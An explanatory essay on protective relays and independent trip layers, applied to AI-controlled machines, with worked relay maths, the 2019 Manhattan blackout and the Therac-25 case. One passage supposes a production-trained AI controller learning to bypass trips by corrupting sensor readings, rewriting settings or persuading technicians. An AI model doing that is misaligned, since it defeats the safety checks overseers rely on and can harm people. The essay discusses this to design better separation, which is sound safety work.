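# Protective relays as a model for cutting off AI-controlled machines

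## What is a protective relay, and how does it differ from the control system?

A protective relay is a device that measures electrical quantities, such as the current in a power line, and signals a circuit breaker to open when they meet a preset condition. Engineers call the opening of the breaker a *trip*. Utilities put relays on lines, transformers and generators, and factories put them on large motors. Relays mainly limit the damage from short circuits, in which current leaves its intended path and rises within milliseconds to many times its normal value. They have done this since the early twentieth century.

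The control system is the equipment and software that run the process in normal operation. It starts pumps, sets the output of generators, and opens and closes breakers when an operator asks. On most days a protective relay only takes measurements, but it can disconnect the equipment regardless of the control system's commands. That makes it worth studying now that AI models have begun to control machines.

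### From fault to open breaker

The small breakers in a household panel sense current internally and open by themselves. Breakers for medium voltage (2.4 to 35 kilovolts) and above need an external device to trip them. The online textbook chapter *Introduction to Protective Relaying* gives two reasons for this. Manufacturers don't have to build an accurate, rugged current sensor into a large breaker, and engineers can trip the breaker on practically any condition, not just high current. The second reason matters more here, because it means the breaker will open when any device an engineer has wired to its trip input signals it to.

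Suppose a storm drops a branch across two conductors of a 12.47-kilovolt overhead line. The line normally carries 300 amperes, and the current jumps to 4,000. (The figures are illustrative, but ordinary.)

1. Current transformers around the conductors produce a small copy of the line current. With a ratio of 600 to 5, the normal 300 amperes become 2.5 amperes at the relay, and the fault's 4,000 become about 33. Voltage transformers likewise bring the 7,200 volts between each conductor and ground down to 120.
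2. The relay compares the copy with its *pickup*, the value at which it begins to act. A pickup of 5 amperes corresponds to 600 on the line, twice the normal load. Engineers chose that number in advance. Together with the delays and the logic, it makes up the relay's *settings*.
3. After a delay that may depend on the size of the current, the relay closes a contact. The contact completes a circuit fed by the station battery, typically at 125 volts DC. The battery is there because a fault can pull down the AC supply at exactly the moment when the breaker needs energy to open.
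4. Battery current flows through the trip coil, an electromagnet inside the breaker. The coil releases a latch, a charged spring drives the main contacts apart, and the arc between them goes out as the alternating current passes through zero.
5. A small auxiliary contact, moved by the same mechanism, opens and disconnects the trip coil. Without it, a relay that kept sending its trip signal would overheat the coil and drain the battery.

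A typical digital relay detects a fault and trips in 8 to 16 milliseconds, and the fastest do so in under 2, according to Schweitzer and Whitehead's *Resetting Protection System Complexity* (2019). Both work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes relays. The breaker's mechanism adds some tens of milliseconds, so the breaker opens before a person watching a screen could finish reading the alarm.

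The relay is one of several parts that must work to cut the power, and it is not the least reliable of them. In their reliability calculations, Schweitzer and Whitehead assume that hardware failures put a circuit breaker out of action for 300 millionths of the time, or about 2.6 hours a year. They assume 100 millionths for the relay's hardware, 50 for the DC power system and 10 for each current transformer. By these figures, the breaker, a heavy mechanical device, is the part most likely to be unavailable, and even a sophisticated relay can't open a breaker that has stuck.

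After a relay trips a breaker, the next step depends on the equipment. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, such as a branch that falls clear or an arc that goes out once the voltage is gone. Utilities often add a reclosing relay for this reason. It closes the breaker again to test the line and trips it again if the fault is still there. People at home may see their lights blink a few times and then stay on.

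Reclosing a breaker is a bad idea after a fault inside a transformer, because re-energizing the transformer could wreck it, or after a breaker has failed to open and neighbouring breakers have had to clear the fault. In these cases, engineers send the trip through a *lockout relay*, a latching switch that trips one or more breakers and, in the same movement, interrupts the circuits that could close them. It stays latched after the fault has gone. With a traditional lockout relay, someone has to walk to the panel, find out what happened and turn a handle before anything can close the breakers again.

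If the breaker on the storm-hit line had stuck, the episode would have ended with neighbouring breakers open, a lockout relay latched, and a technician on the way.

### The control chain

In normal operation, commands take a longer route. An operator monitors the plant through supervisory software and uses it to send commands to a controller near the equipment. The controller turns each command into electrical signals, and an *actuator*, such as a motor, valve, heater or breaker, turns those signals into a physical effect. In a factory, the controller is often a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches outputs in a fixed cycle.

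Schweitzer and Whitehead recount how this chain developed on the grid over decades. Utilities began in the 1920s with control boards inside power plants and substations. In the 1950s they added special-purpose analog computers that scheduled generators for the lowest cost, and digital computers took over that work from the late 1960s. Remote terminal units, which are boxes in the substation that send measurements to the central system, followed about a decade later. The industry calls the central system SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition.

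Suppose an operator wants to take the same line out of service for maintenance. The operator selects the breaker on a screen, the SCADA system sends a message, and equipment in the substation closes a contact. This energizes the breaker's trip coil, the same coil the relay used during the storm.

The control and protection chains usually meet at the breaker, and often not before it. The operator's command may pass through servers, networks and several layers of software to get there, while the trip command needs a relay contact, a voltage source and a coil. Schweitzer and Whitehead point out that circuits of this kind are still simple, reliable and easy to troubleshoot.

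If the control system holds its "close" command while the relay orders a trip, a power breaker opens anyway, a feature engineers call *trip-free*. A further circuit stops it from closing again on that same signal. If nothing has latched, though, the control system can withdraw its command, issue a new one and put the equipment back in service. This is why it matters, with a faulty or hostile controller, that the lockout relay has to be reset by hand.

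The control system and the relay also take different inputs. A controller works from goals, such as a schedule, a target temperature or an operator's request, while an overcurrent relay works from a measurement and a limit. Nobody has to diagnose the cause before the relay trips, because a fallen branch, a crashed program and a mistyped command all produce the same trip if they produce the same current for the same time.

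The *trip layer* is the full set of sensors, logic, power supply and breakers that can stop equipment without the control system's help. It needs all of these parts. A relay that got its measurements from the controller, or its power from the controller's supply, would lose much of its value as protection.

### Three generations of relay

The earliest relays were electromechanical. In a typical one, current from the current transformer energizes electromagnets that exert a turning force on an aluminium disk about four inches across, while a spiral spring holds it back. When the current exceeds the pickup, the disk starts to rotate, faster for larger currents, and at the end of its travel it closes the trip contact. Solid-state relays, which became practical after the transistor arrived in the 1950s, did the same detecting and timing with electronic circuits. Microprocessor relays came on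 the market in 1984. They convert the measurements to numbers and run the protection as a program. They can also test themselves, estimate where on the line a fault lies and record what happened before a trip. Even relays with no moving disk still have a setting called the "time dial". In all three generations the protection is *non-learned*, meaning that it follows rules and settings that people wrote rather than parameters that a training process fitted to data. However, the newest generation also puts a lot of other software and network access in the same box, which complicates any claim that relays are separate from control.

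### Two ways to be wrong

In a 1962 textbook on relays, which Schweitzer and Whitehead quote, Warrington distinguishes relays from ordinary instruments, which need sustained accuracy. A relay needs reliability above all, because it may monitor a circuit for years before anything happens and must then respond immediately and correctly.

Reliability in this sense has two parts. *Dependability* is the likelihood that a relay trips when it should, and *security against false trips* is the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. (Engineers just say "security", which can be confused with cybersecurity.) A needless trip is called a *nuisance trip*. Regulators use *misoperation* to cover needless trips, late trips and failures to trip.

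The two halves conflict. If a branch that conducts poorly touched the line above, the total current might reach only 450 amperes, and the relay would not trip because its pickup is 600. Lowering the pickup to 350 would catch that fault, but it would also black out the neighbourhood when air conditioners pushed the load to 360 on a hot afternoon.

Adding relays shifts the trade-off between missed faults and false trips. Suppose each relay misses 1 fault in 100 and trips falsely on 1 harmless disturbance in 100, and the errors are independent.

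| Arrangement | Missed faults | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two relays, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Two relays, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three relays, any two must agree | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Voting among three relays can help, but the calculated benefit depends on the relays failing independently. If all three run on the same battery and it dies, they all miss every fault, and if all three have the same wrong setting, they all make the same mistake.

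Both definitions assume that a trip leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which a machine or process can remain without doing harm. When a branch is lying across a power line, opening the breaker brings the line close to a safe state. Customers lose power, which is sometimes serious, but the arc stops. Relay engineers can usually assume that disconnecting a faulted circuit is better than leaving it connected. But a humanoid robot that loses power mid-step falls over, along with whatever it is carrying, so cutting its power may not be safe.

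### What "AI-controlled actuator" covers in late 2026

Here, an actuator is AI-controlled when a trained model chooses the commands that move it, whether the model sends them itself or instructs other software that does. The definition would cover a model that adjusts a chemical plant's valves or switches a substation's breakers. The clearest recent examples are robots.

Many humanoids run on two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes. An "embodied reasoning" model draws up a high-level plan. A vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text, turns the plan into low-level commands. In the control chain, the first model replaces the supervisory software and often much of the operator's role, while the second takes over much of the controller's work.

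Google DeepMind released a new model of the second type, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* product page, it can control any type of robot, from tabletop machines to full humanoids. The company tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in sequenced containers. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

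The success rate was 96%. DeepMind called the work a proof of concept and did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, so the figure could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. The rate also doesn't distinguish a harmless failure, such as leaving a bracket in the bin, from a dangerous one, such as swinging an arm into a bystander.

DeepMind also published a test of whether disguised requests can make a robot's model behave unsafely. According to 凤凰网, the company's general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. This resistance is learned behaviour in the same kind of system that issues the commands, so it belongs to the control chain and not to a trip layer.

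The second case uses general-purpose language models that were not built for a particular robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) put such models in control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models used coding software to write and run programs that moved the robot. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model first had five practice episodes. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written.

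OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 full successes in 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. Results varied widely by task. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Yet across all the models, only five simulated dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Such uneven performance makes a system hard to supervise, because success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next.

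How well a language model controls a robot depends on how it is connected to the machine. In earlier tests, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot. A trip layer can be designed without regard to much of this variety, because the last step is current through a motor whether a model moves the arm itself or instructs a second model to do it. A humanoid on battery power has no substation breaker, but a switch between its battery and its motor drives could serve the same purpose.

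Robots also give a reason to want such a switch. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the 30% rate does not estimate how often this would happen in a real kitchen. But the results show that good behaviour in text did not carry over to controlling a robot, which the text answers alone would not have revealed.

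A relay-like device would not have to work out whether the arm moved because of a misread image, a software bug or a bad goal. It would need a quantity to measure and a limit to compare it with, and it is far from obvious what those would be for a knife moving toward a toddler. It is unclear whether a device without access to the controller's reasoning could stop the controller from doing physical harm.

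## How does a relay decide to trip, and how are many relays coordinated?

An overcurrent relay measures current and trips sooner when the current is larger, so its limit is a curve rather than a single number. Relays with such curves have been on sale for more than a hundred years (Guzmán, Anderson and Labuschagne, 2013, *Adaptive Inverse-Time Elements Take Microprocessor-Based Technology Beyond Emulating Electromechanical Relays*).

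Relays need to trip quickly on heavy faults. According to Schneider Electric's *Fundamentals of Protection Practice*, a fault arc can burn through copper conductors or weld a transformer's core together within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. The energy released is proportional to the fault's duration and to the square of its current, so a fault with ten times the current releases the same energy in a hundredth of the time.

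A current slightly above the pickup is often harmless. A large motor may be starting, or the refrigerators and water heaters in a district may have all come on at once after a long outage. A delay of a few seconds lets many of these surges pass without a trip.

### The inverse-time rule

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, publishes several of these curves. Schneider Electric's *Overcurrent Protection for Phase and Earthfaults* recommends the "standard inverse" curve for most cases:

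t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

- t is the time in seconds between the current passing the pickup and the relay's trip signal.
- I is the measured current.
- Is is the pickup. Only the ratio I/Is matters, so the same curve works for a small motor and a large line.
- TMS is the time multiplier setting, which stretches or shrinks the whole curve. Doubling it doubles every trip time.
- 0.14 and 0.02 are constants that give this curve its shape.

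For example, the relay on a feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, might have a pickup of 400 amperes and a TMS of 0.1. During a 4,000-ampere fault, I/Is is 10. Raising 10 to the power 0.02 gives 1.0471, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.0471. Dividing 0.14 by that gives 2.97, and multiplying by the TMS gives a trip time of about 0.30 seconds.

At 480 amperes the ratio is 1.2 and the relay takes about 3.8 seconds to trip, while at 390 amperes it never trips.

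If 390 amperes slowly overheats the cable, this relay is the wrong device to prevent it. Schneider Electric distinguishes overcurrent protection, which is meant to clear faults, from overload protection, which is timed according to how much heat the equipment can withstand. Setting the pickup just above the normal load provides some overload protection, but only as a by-product.

The formula gives the trip time t for a constant current, but real fault currents change. Guzmán and colleagues describe how a digital relay therefore recalculates t from the present current eight times per cycle, or 480 times a second on a 60-hertz grid. Each time, it adds 1/(480t) to a running total, and it trips when the total reaches 1. The total represents the angle through which the aluminium disk in an older relay would have turned.

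At 4,000 amperes each step adds about 0.007, so the relay trips after 143 steps. If the feeder instead carries 480 amperes for two seconds before the fault worsens to 4,000, the total has already reached 0.52 when the current rises, and the relay trips 0.14 seconds later. If the current drops below the pickup before the trip, the program either clears the total at once or counts it down gradually, as a spring would turn the disk back.

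Engineers set a relay's pickup current above the largest load the circuit should carry and below the smallest fault current that might occur. They also leave enough margin above the load for the relay to reset. Schneider Electric gives 0.95 as the typical ratio of reset current to pickup current for a modern relay, so a relay with a 400-ampere pickup resets only when the current falls below 380 amperes. If a feeder regularly carried 390 amperes, a relay that picked up during a brief surge might not reset afterwards.

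Other curves suit other loads. The IEC's "extremely inverse" curve replaces the fraction in the formula above with 80 / ((I/Is)² − 1). With the same pickup and TMS, the feeder relay would then trip in 0.08 seconds at 4,000 amperes but take 18 seconds at 480. Schneider Electric recommends this curve for circuits full of refrigerators, pumps and water heaters, whose combined demand peaks when the power returns. Most overcurrent relays also have an instantaneous element, which trips without intentional delay above a much higher limit.

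### Making relays wait for each other

The current that feeds a fault passes through every relay between the source and the fault. If they all tripped together, a tree branch on one feeder would black out everything the substation supplies. *Coordination* means choosing settings so that the device nearest the fault trips first and the others trip only if it fails.

The simplest approach gives each relay a fixed delay, longer for relays nearer the source. But faults near the source carry the most current, and this approach clears them most slowly. In an example from Schneider Electric with four relays in a row, the relay nearest the source waits 1.8 seconds. With the inverse settings in the same example, the formula gives that relay a delay of about 0.45 seconds for a 6,000-ampere fault at its location.

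Engineers could also give each relay a different pickup and no delay, since a fault farther from the source draws less current. This works when something with a lot of impedance (opposition to alternating current), such as a transformer, separates the relays, but not when only a short cable does. Schneider Electric calculates that a fault at the far end of a 200-metre cable draws 8,800 amperes. Moving the fault a few metres, to the other side of the next breaker, changes the current by about 0.1%, which is too little for any practical relay to detect. And if the source weakened, for example because fewer generators were running, even a fault at the near end might draw only 6,800 amperes, and a relay set at 8,800 would protect none of the cable.

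The inverse-time curve uses both current and time, and Schneider Electric traces its development to these two problems.

Suppose the relay upstream of our feeder has a pickup of 600 amperes, because it carries the load of several feeders. At 4,000 amperes it must wait 0.3 seconds longer than the feeder relay, so it should trip at about 0.60 seconds. Its I/Is is 6.67, and with a TMS of 1 the formula would give 3.62 seconds. To trip at 0.60 seconds instead, it needs a TMS of about 0.165.

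| Current (amperes) | Feeder relay trips after | Upstream relay would trip after |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | never | never |
| 480 | 3.8 s | never |
| 800 | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 2,000 | 0.43 s | 0.95 s |
| 4,000 | 0.30 s | 0.60 s |
| 8,000 | 0.23 s | 0.43 s |

The extra 0.3 seconds, the *grading margin*, has to cover everything that could make the feeder's protection late or the upstream relay early. Schneider Electric's method allows for timing errors in the relays (twice 5%) and errors in the current transformers (10%), together 20% of the feeder relay's 0.30 seconds, or 0.06 seconds. GE Power Management's *Coordination Time in Feeder Relays* (2002) allows 0.08 seconds for the feeder breaker to interrupt the current. Another 0.02 seconds covers overshoot, the time a relay may keep operating after the current has stopped, and 0.03 is a safety margin. The total is 0.19 seconds, so 0.3 leaves some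 slack. Electromechanical relays need more, typically 0.4 seconds, partly because their spinning disks keep turning for a moment after the current stops.

The gap between the two relays widens as the current falls, so engineers begin with the largest fault current they expect. These settings are fine if that current is 4,000 amperes. But if the utility later installs a bigger transformer and the largest fault current rises to 8,000 amperes, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 seconds and most of the slack is gone. Both relays would still pass a test of their individual settings, so someone has to notice that the network has changed and redo the calculation. This is why Schneider Electric advises checking settings at intervals.

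According to ABB's *Relay Coordination*, time grading is best suited to radial networks, in which power flows outward from one source. Each additional relay in the series adds another time margin. In a loop, such as two parallel lines feeding the same substation, a fault on one line draws current through both, and ordinary overcurrent relays would disconnect both whatever their settings. Engineers therefore add directional relays at the receiving end. These compare the timing of the current and voltage waves to determine the fault current's direction, and trip only when it flows into the protected line.

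All of this depends on a fault having a location in the circuit, which a bad decision by an AI model may not have.

### Zones, backup and stuck breakers

Engineers divide a network into *zones*, each containing a piece of equipment such as a line, a transformer or a busbar (the heavy conductor that joins several lines in a substation). Each zone has breakers at its edges, and only those breakers should open when a fault occurs inside it.

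Ideally, neighbouring zones overlap around the breaker between them, so that no stretch of conductor is unprotected. A zone usually ends at its current transformers, and sometimes there is room for these on only one side of a breaker. If a fault then occurs between the breaker and the transformers, the busbar's relays open the breaker, but the far end of the line keeps feeding the fault. A common remedy is *intertripping*, in which the relays at one end send a trip signal to the breaker at the other.

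Backup protection covers failures of relays and breakers. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* gives the international definition, which includes any fault that other protection doesn't clear in the required time. Backup is slower by definition, because it has to give the main protection time to work.

Michael Thompson, in *The Power of Modern Relays Enables Fundamental Changes in Protection and Control*, describes two ways to provide backup protection. Distribution networks and factories typically rely on the next relay upstream. If our feeder relay is dead or its breaker has stuck, the upstream relay trips after 0.60 seconds. It opens its own breaker in either case, so it doesn't need to determine which of the two failed.

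But that breaker supplies more people. If it supplies six feeders with 1,000 customers each, 6,000 customers lose power rather than 1,000, even though five of the six feeders have no fault. The fault also lasts about twice as long. Utilities often accept this on low-voltage neighbourhood lines to keep the equipment simple.

On transmission lines, a late trip can destabilize the wider grid, and a relay at one substation may not detect every fault beyond the next one, so utilities typically install two independent relays for each line. Doubling the breakers would cost far more, so they use one breaker and add *breaker-failure protection*. When either relay sends a trip signal, a timer starts. A working breaker interrupts the current within several hundredths of a second. If current is still flowing after, say, 0.2 seconds, the scheme treats the breaker as stuck and trips every neighbouring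 breaker that could feed the fault. This is faster than waiting for distant relays to time out, but it still disconnects everything those breakers supply.

Part of Manhattan lost power this way on the evening of 13 July 2019, after a 13,000-volt distribution cable failed at West 64th Street and West End Avenue. Wagman (2019) reported in *Con Edison blames a protective relay system failure for NYC blackout* that neither the primary nor the backup relays isolated the fault. A transmission substation at West 49th Street, the last layer of backup, eventually did, but this cut off power to much of the West Side. T&D World reported that about 72,000 customers lost power, and the Associated Press (2019) described a 40-block blackout that included Times Square and Rockefeller Center and lasted about five hours.

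Having two sets of relays hadn't helped. Schneider Electric says backup protection should ideally have its own current and voltage transformers, relays, trip coils and DC supply, but that utilities rarely achieve this. The main and backup protection often share voltage transformers, for example, to save money and space.

### Relays that measure something other than high current

A modern relay often contains several *elements*, each of which makes its own comparison. Engineers label them on drawings with standard numbers: 51 for overcurrent with a time delay, 87 for differential, 21 for distance, 27 for low voltage, 59 for high voltage, and 81 for frequency.

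A *differential* element compares the current entering a zone with the current leaving it. In a healthy line the two match, apart from small measurement errors. If 1,000 amperes go in and 700 come out, 300 are escaping somewhere inside, and the relay trips even though neither number is unusual. A fixed limit on the difference could trip the relay during a fault elsewhere. With 10,000 amperes going in and 9,800 measured coming out, the 200-ampere difference may be only transformer error. Many differential elements therefore compare the difference with a percentage of the current passing through, such as 25%, so that the internal fault, at 35%, trips the relay and the distant one, at 2%, does not. Since the element responds only to its own zone, it needs no grading delay, but on a long line it needs a communications link to bring the two measurements together.

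A *distance* element divides voltage by current to get the impedance between the relay and the fault. A transmission line at 80,000 volts to ground, carrying 500 amperes, has an apparent impedance of 160 ohms. During a fault, the voltage at the relay might drop to 30,000 volts while the current rises to 5,000 amperes, which gives 6 ohms. If the conductors have 0.4 ohms per kilometre, the fault is 15 kilometres away. The relay compares this impedance with that of the line it protects. It trips immediately for faults along most of the line and after a delay for faults at or beyond the far end, where it acts as backup for other relays. Protecta's *IED-EP+ Setting guide for the distance protection function* describes the fuller calculation that a real relay makes. The relay calculates resistance and reactance, the two components of impedance, for six possible fault paths, plots the results as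 six points and checks whether any lies inside a polygon. The polygon's width allows for the resistance of the electric arc at the fault.

*Voltage* elements compare the measured voltage with an upper or lower limit. Guzmán and colleagues describe one for Eskom, South Africa's national electricity company, which needed to disconnect customers quickly when the grid's voltage was about to collapse. The element starts to act when the voltage has dropped by more than 15%. By its formula, it trips after about 13 seconds at 80% of normal voltage and after 4.6 seconds at 50%. Below 20% it does nothing, because the line is presumably already dead. It also does nothing if the relay has detected a loss of its own voltage measurement, since a blown fuse in the measuring circuit would otherwise look like a collapsing grid.

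A *frequency* element times the cycles of the voltage wave and compares the result with a limit. When generators supply less power than customers draw, the spinning machines slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. A relay might trip at 59 hertz on a 60-hertz system, opening feeder breakers to reduce demand. *Transmission line trip triggers power outages across island* (Connors, 2026) reports that thousands of customers across Newfoundland lost power on 13 November 2026 after a transmission line tripped. The utility called it an "under frequency load shedding event". In such an event, relays deliberately disconnect some customers, usually on feeders that have no fault, so that the rest of the grid can keep running.

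### What "non-learned" means for a relay

Each of these elements takes a few measured quantities and applies a rule that someone wrote. The rule can be elaborate, and its threshold can vary. Guzmán and colleagues describe an overcurrent element whose pickup follows the feeder's recent demand, so that the relay is more sensitive at night, when the load is light, than on a busy afternoon. The rule is still non-learned, because an engineer chose the equation and anyone who has it can work out the pickup. But unlike with a fixed pickup, a controller could raise the threshold by gradually raising the load.

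Because the rule is published, a technician can check whether the relay follows it. In an *injection test*, the technician disconnects the relay from its current transformers and feeds it currents from a calibrated test set. Suppose our feeder has 600-to-5 current transformers, which divide the current by 120.

1. The technician injects 3.25 amperes, equivalent to 390 on the line, and waits. The relay should not trip.
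2. At 4.0 amperes, equivalent to 480, it should trip after about 3.8 seconds.
3. At 33.3 amperes, equivalent to 4,000, it should trip after about 0.30 seconds.

The expected results and the permitted error are set before the test begins. An ABB relay manual on ManualsLib gives a timing accuracy of 2% or 40 milliseconds, whichever is greater, so a result between 0.26 and 0.34 seconds passes at the highest current. IEC's *Measuring relays and protection equipment* (2009) allows larger errors near the pickup current. It also gives procedures for measuring reset times, overshoot and the response to sudden changes in current, so a manufacturer and a customer can run the same tests and compare results.

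The curve is smooth and has one input, so engineers can check most of it by testing a few points. They have no comparable test for a model that moves a robot arm based on camera images. They can try the model on thousands of scenes and count the failures, but no published formula gives the correct movement for the next scene. The contrast is sharpest for a single relay element, since testing with three injected currents won't reveal every bug in the rest of a modern relay's software.

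Injection tests also don't show whether the settings are correct. A relay with its pickup set to 4,000 amperes instead of the intended 400 would pass a test based on 4,000.

Relays need regular tests because, as Schneider Electric observes, contacts can tarnish and coils can break unnoticed during the long wait between faults. A digital relay's self-tests help, but Thompson lists several things they can't confirm, including whether a reading of 5 amperes is accurate and whether closing the output contact will energize the breaker's trip coil. A separate monitoring circuit can check the coil and its wiring continuously. Technicians can test the current transformers along with the relay by passing a large current through the main conductor, which is slower and more awkward than injecting a few amperes at the relay.

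A flawed connection between some of the sensors and the relays caused the Manhattan blackout. Con Edison (2019) announced this finding two weeks later, after its engineers had reviewed 15 years of operating data, taken equipment at the 65th Street substation out of service and simulated the event.

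## What does a separate trip layer offer against a faulty AI controller?

A trip layer protects against a faulty controller only if the trip layer still works despite the fault. So its value depends on what it shares with the controller, and the two can share a lot without anyone noticing.

Suppose an AI model controls an electric heater in a chemical tank. The model should keep the tank near 80 °C, and the contents start to decompose at 150 °C. A separate trip cuts the heater's power at 120 °C. Engineers can separate this trip from the model in five respects: sensing, logic, power supply, means of stopping, and authority to change settings.

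### What each kind of separation blocks

The trip needs its own thermometer. If the model's thermometer works loose and reads 25 °C, the model will keep heating. A trip wired to the same thermometer will also get 25 °C and do nothing while the tank overheats. A separate thermometer prevents this failure and any in which the controller corrupts the reading.

The check of the temperature against the 120 °C limit should run on a separate device from the AI controller, with different software. This protects against crashes, bugs and bad decisions in the controller. A second copy of the controller's program wouldn't help much, because it would make the same mistakes.

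A separate power supply protects against one blown fuse disabling the trip while the heater stays on. Substations use a battery to energize the trip coil. In many process plants, a coil must instead stay energized to hold the heater's contactor (a heavy electrically operated switch) closed, so losing the supply shuts the heater off.

Contactors can also weld shut. If the model and the trip share a contactor that welds, the heater will stay on even though the trip operates correctly. A second contactor in series prevents this. Power grids usually rely on breaker-failure protection instead.

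Control over the settings is the easiest part to forget. A model that can write to the trip device can raise the limit from 120 to 200, disable the trip, or reset it after it has operated. A password doesn't fully prevent this if the model also drafts maintenance orders, because a technician may follow the model's recommendation to raise the limit.

Separating only four of the five parts gives much less than four-fifths of the protection, because a fault can get through a single shared part. Modern relays often put several of the parts in one box.

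### What a shared part costs

Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in ten years, and the trip fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the two fail independently, harm occurs 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times per year, or once in 1,000 years.

These numbers are typical for a process plant. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for trip systems in such plants, designers can't assume that an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). A trip that fails 1 time in 100 is on the border between the standard's two lowest grades of reliability.

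Now suppose that 10% of the controller's dangerous failures also disable the trip, for example because both use one thermometer. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*: one event disables two layers that should fail separately. In that 10% of cases harm is certain. In the other 90% the trip still fails 1 time in 100. The rate is

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 per year,

or about once in 92 years. The shared thermometer has cost more than nine-tenths of the benefit of having a trip.

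The general formula is λ × (s + (1 − s) × p), where λ is how often the controller fails dangerously, s is the share of those failures that disable the trip, and p is the chance that the trip fails on its own. With λ at once in ten years, the average time between harmful events is:

| Share of failures that disable the trip | Trip fails 1 in 100 | Trip fails 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
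| 1% | 503 years | 910 years |
| 10% | 92 years | 99 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 10 years | 10 years |

At a shared fraction of 10%, making the trip device ten times more reliable adds seven years. Even a perfect device would reach only 100 years, because it can't act on a reading it never receives. Cutting the shared fraction to 1% instead adds about 400 years.

This calculation assumes that s depends on chance. That is reasonable for a loose thermometer, which is no more likely to come loose because the trip depends on it, but less reasonable for a capable AI system. A model trained to keep the tank producing might learn that trips end production, and that a certain sensor reading or a writable setting prevents trips. It could then use that reading or setting to keep the tank running, even without any goal of causing harm. For failures of this kind, s could be close to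 100%.

A few such cases would dominate the result. In the 503-year row, accidents disable the trip 1% of the time. If one dangerous command in ten instead came from a model that had bypassed the trip, the average would fall to about 85 years.

Nobody knows how often a model in a real plant would do this, and engineers can't estimate it from failure records for thermometers and fuses. But the model can only use a path that exists. If changing the limit means turning a screw inside a locked cabinet, a more capable model is no better at turning it, although it may be better at persuading someone with the key. So it makes sense to remove all shared paths when the controller is capable, including those that an accident would almost never involve.

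### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine whose software both ran the treatment and did most of the safety checks. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdoses or their complications. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). No AI was involved, but the case is unusually close to an experiment on separating safety checks from control, because an earlier machine had one of the same software faults but different hardware.

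The machine treated shallow tumours directly with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a metal target to produce X-rays, which took a beam current about 100 times larger. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The danger was that the machine could fire the higher-current beam with no target or filter in its path.

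Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to an accelerator that could already run without one. The Therac-20 kept the accelerator's mechanical interlocks and independent circuits for monitoring the beam. AECL designed the successor, the Therac-25, around a computer. It gave more of these safety functions to software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. The Therac-25 still had an interlock system that cut the power after hardware malfunctions.

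In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It estimated a 1 in 100 billion probability that the computer would select the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this number.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared a patient for 180 rads of electrons (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). She typed "x" for X-ray by habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. The software was setting the machine's magnets during that time, and a flaw kept it from registering the change. One part of the program had prepared the beam for X-rays, while another part, running at the same time, moved the turntable to the position for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched.

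The operator started the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and reported delivering 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The detectors that measured the dose had saturated, so the machine registered a huge overdose as an underdose. It classed the event as a pause, which an operator could clear with one key. She pressed it, as she had many times before, and the machine fired again at the patient as he was getting up to find help. He died five months after the accident. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

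AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later the same fault overdosed another patient, who died within a month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction at will by editing the prescription fast enough.

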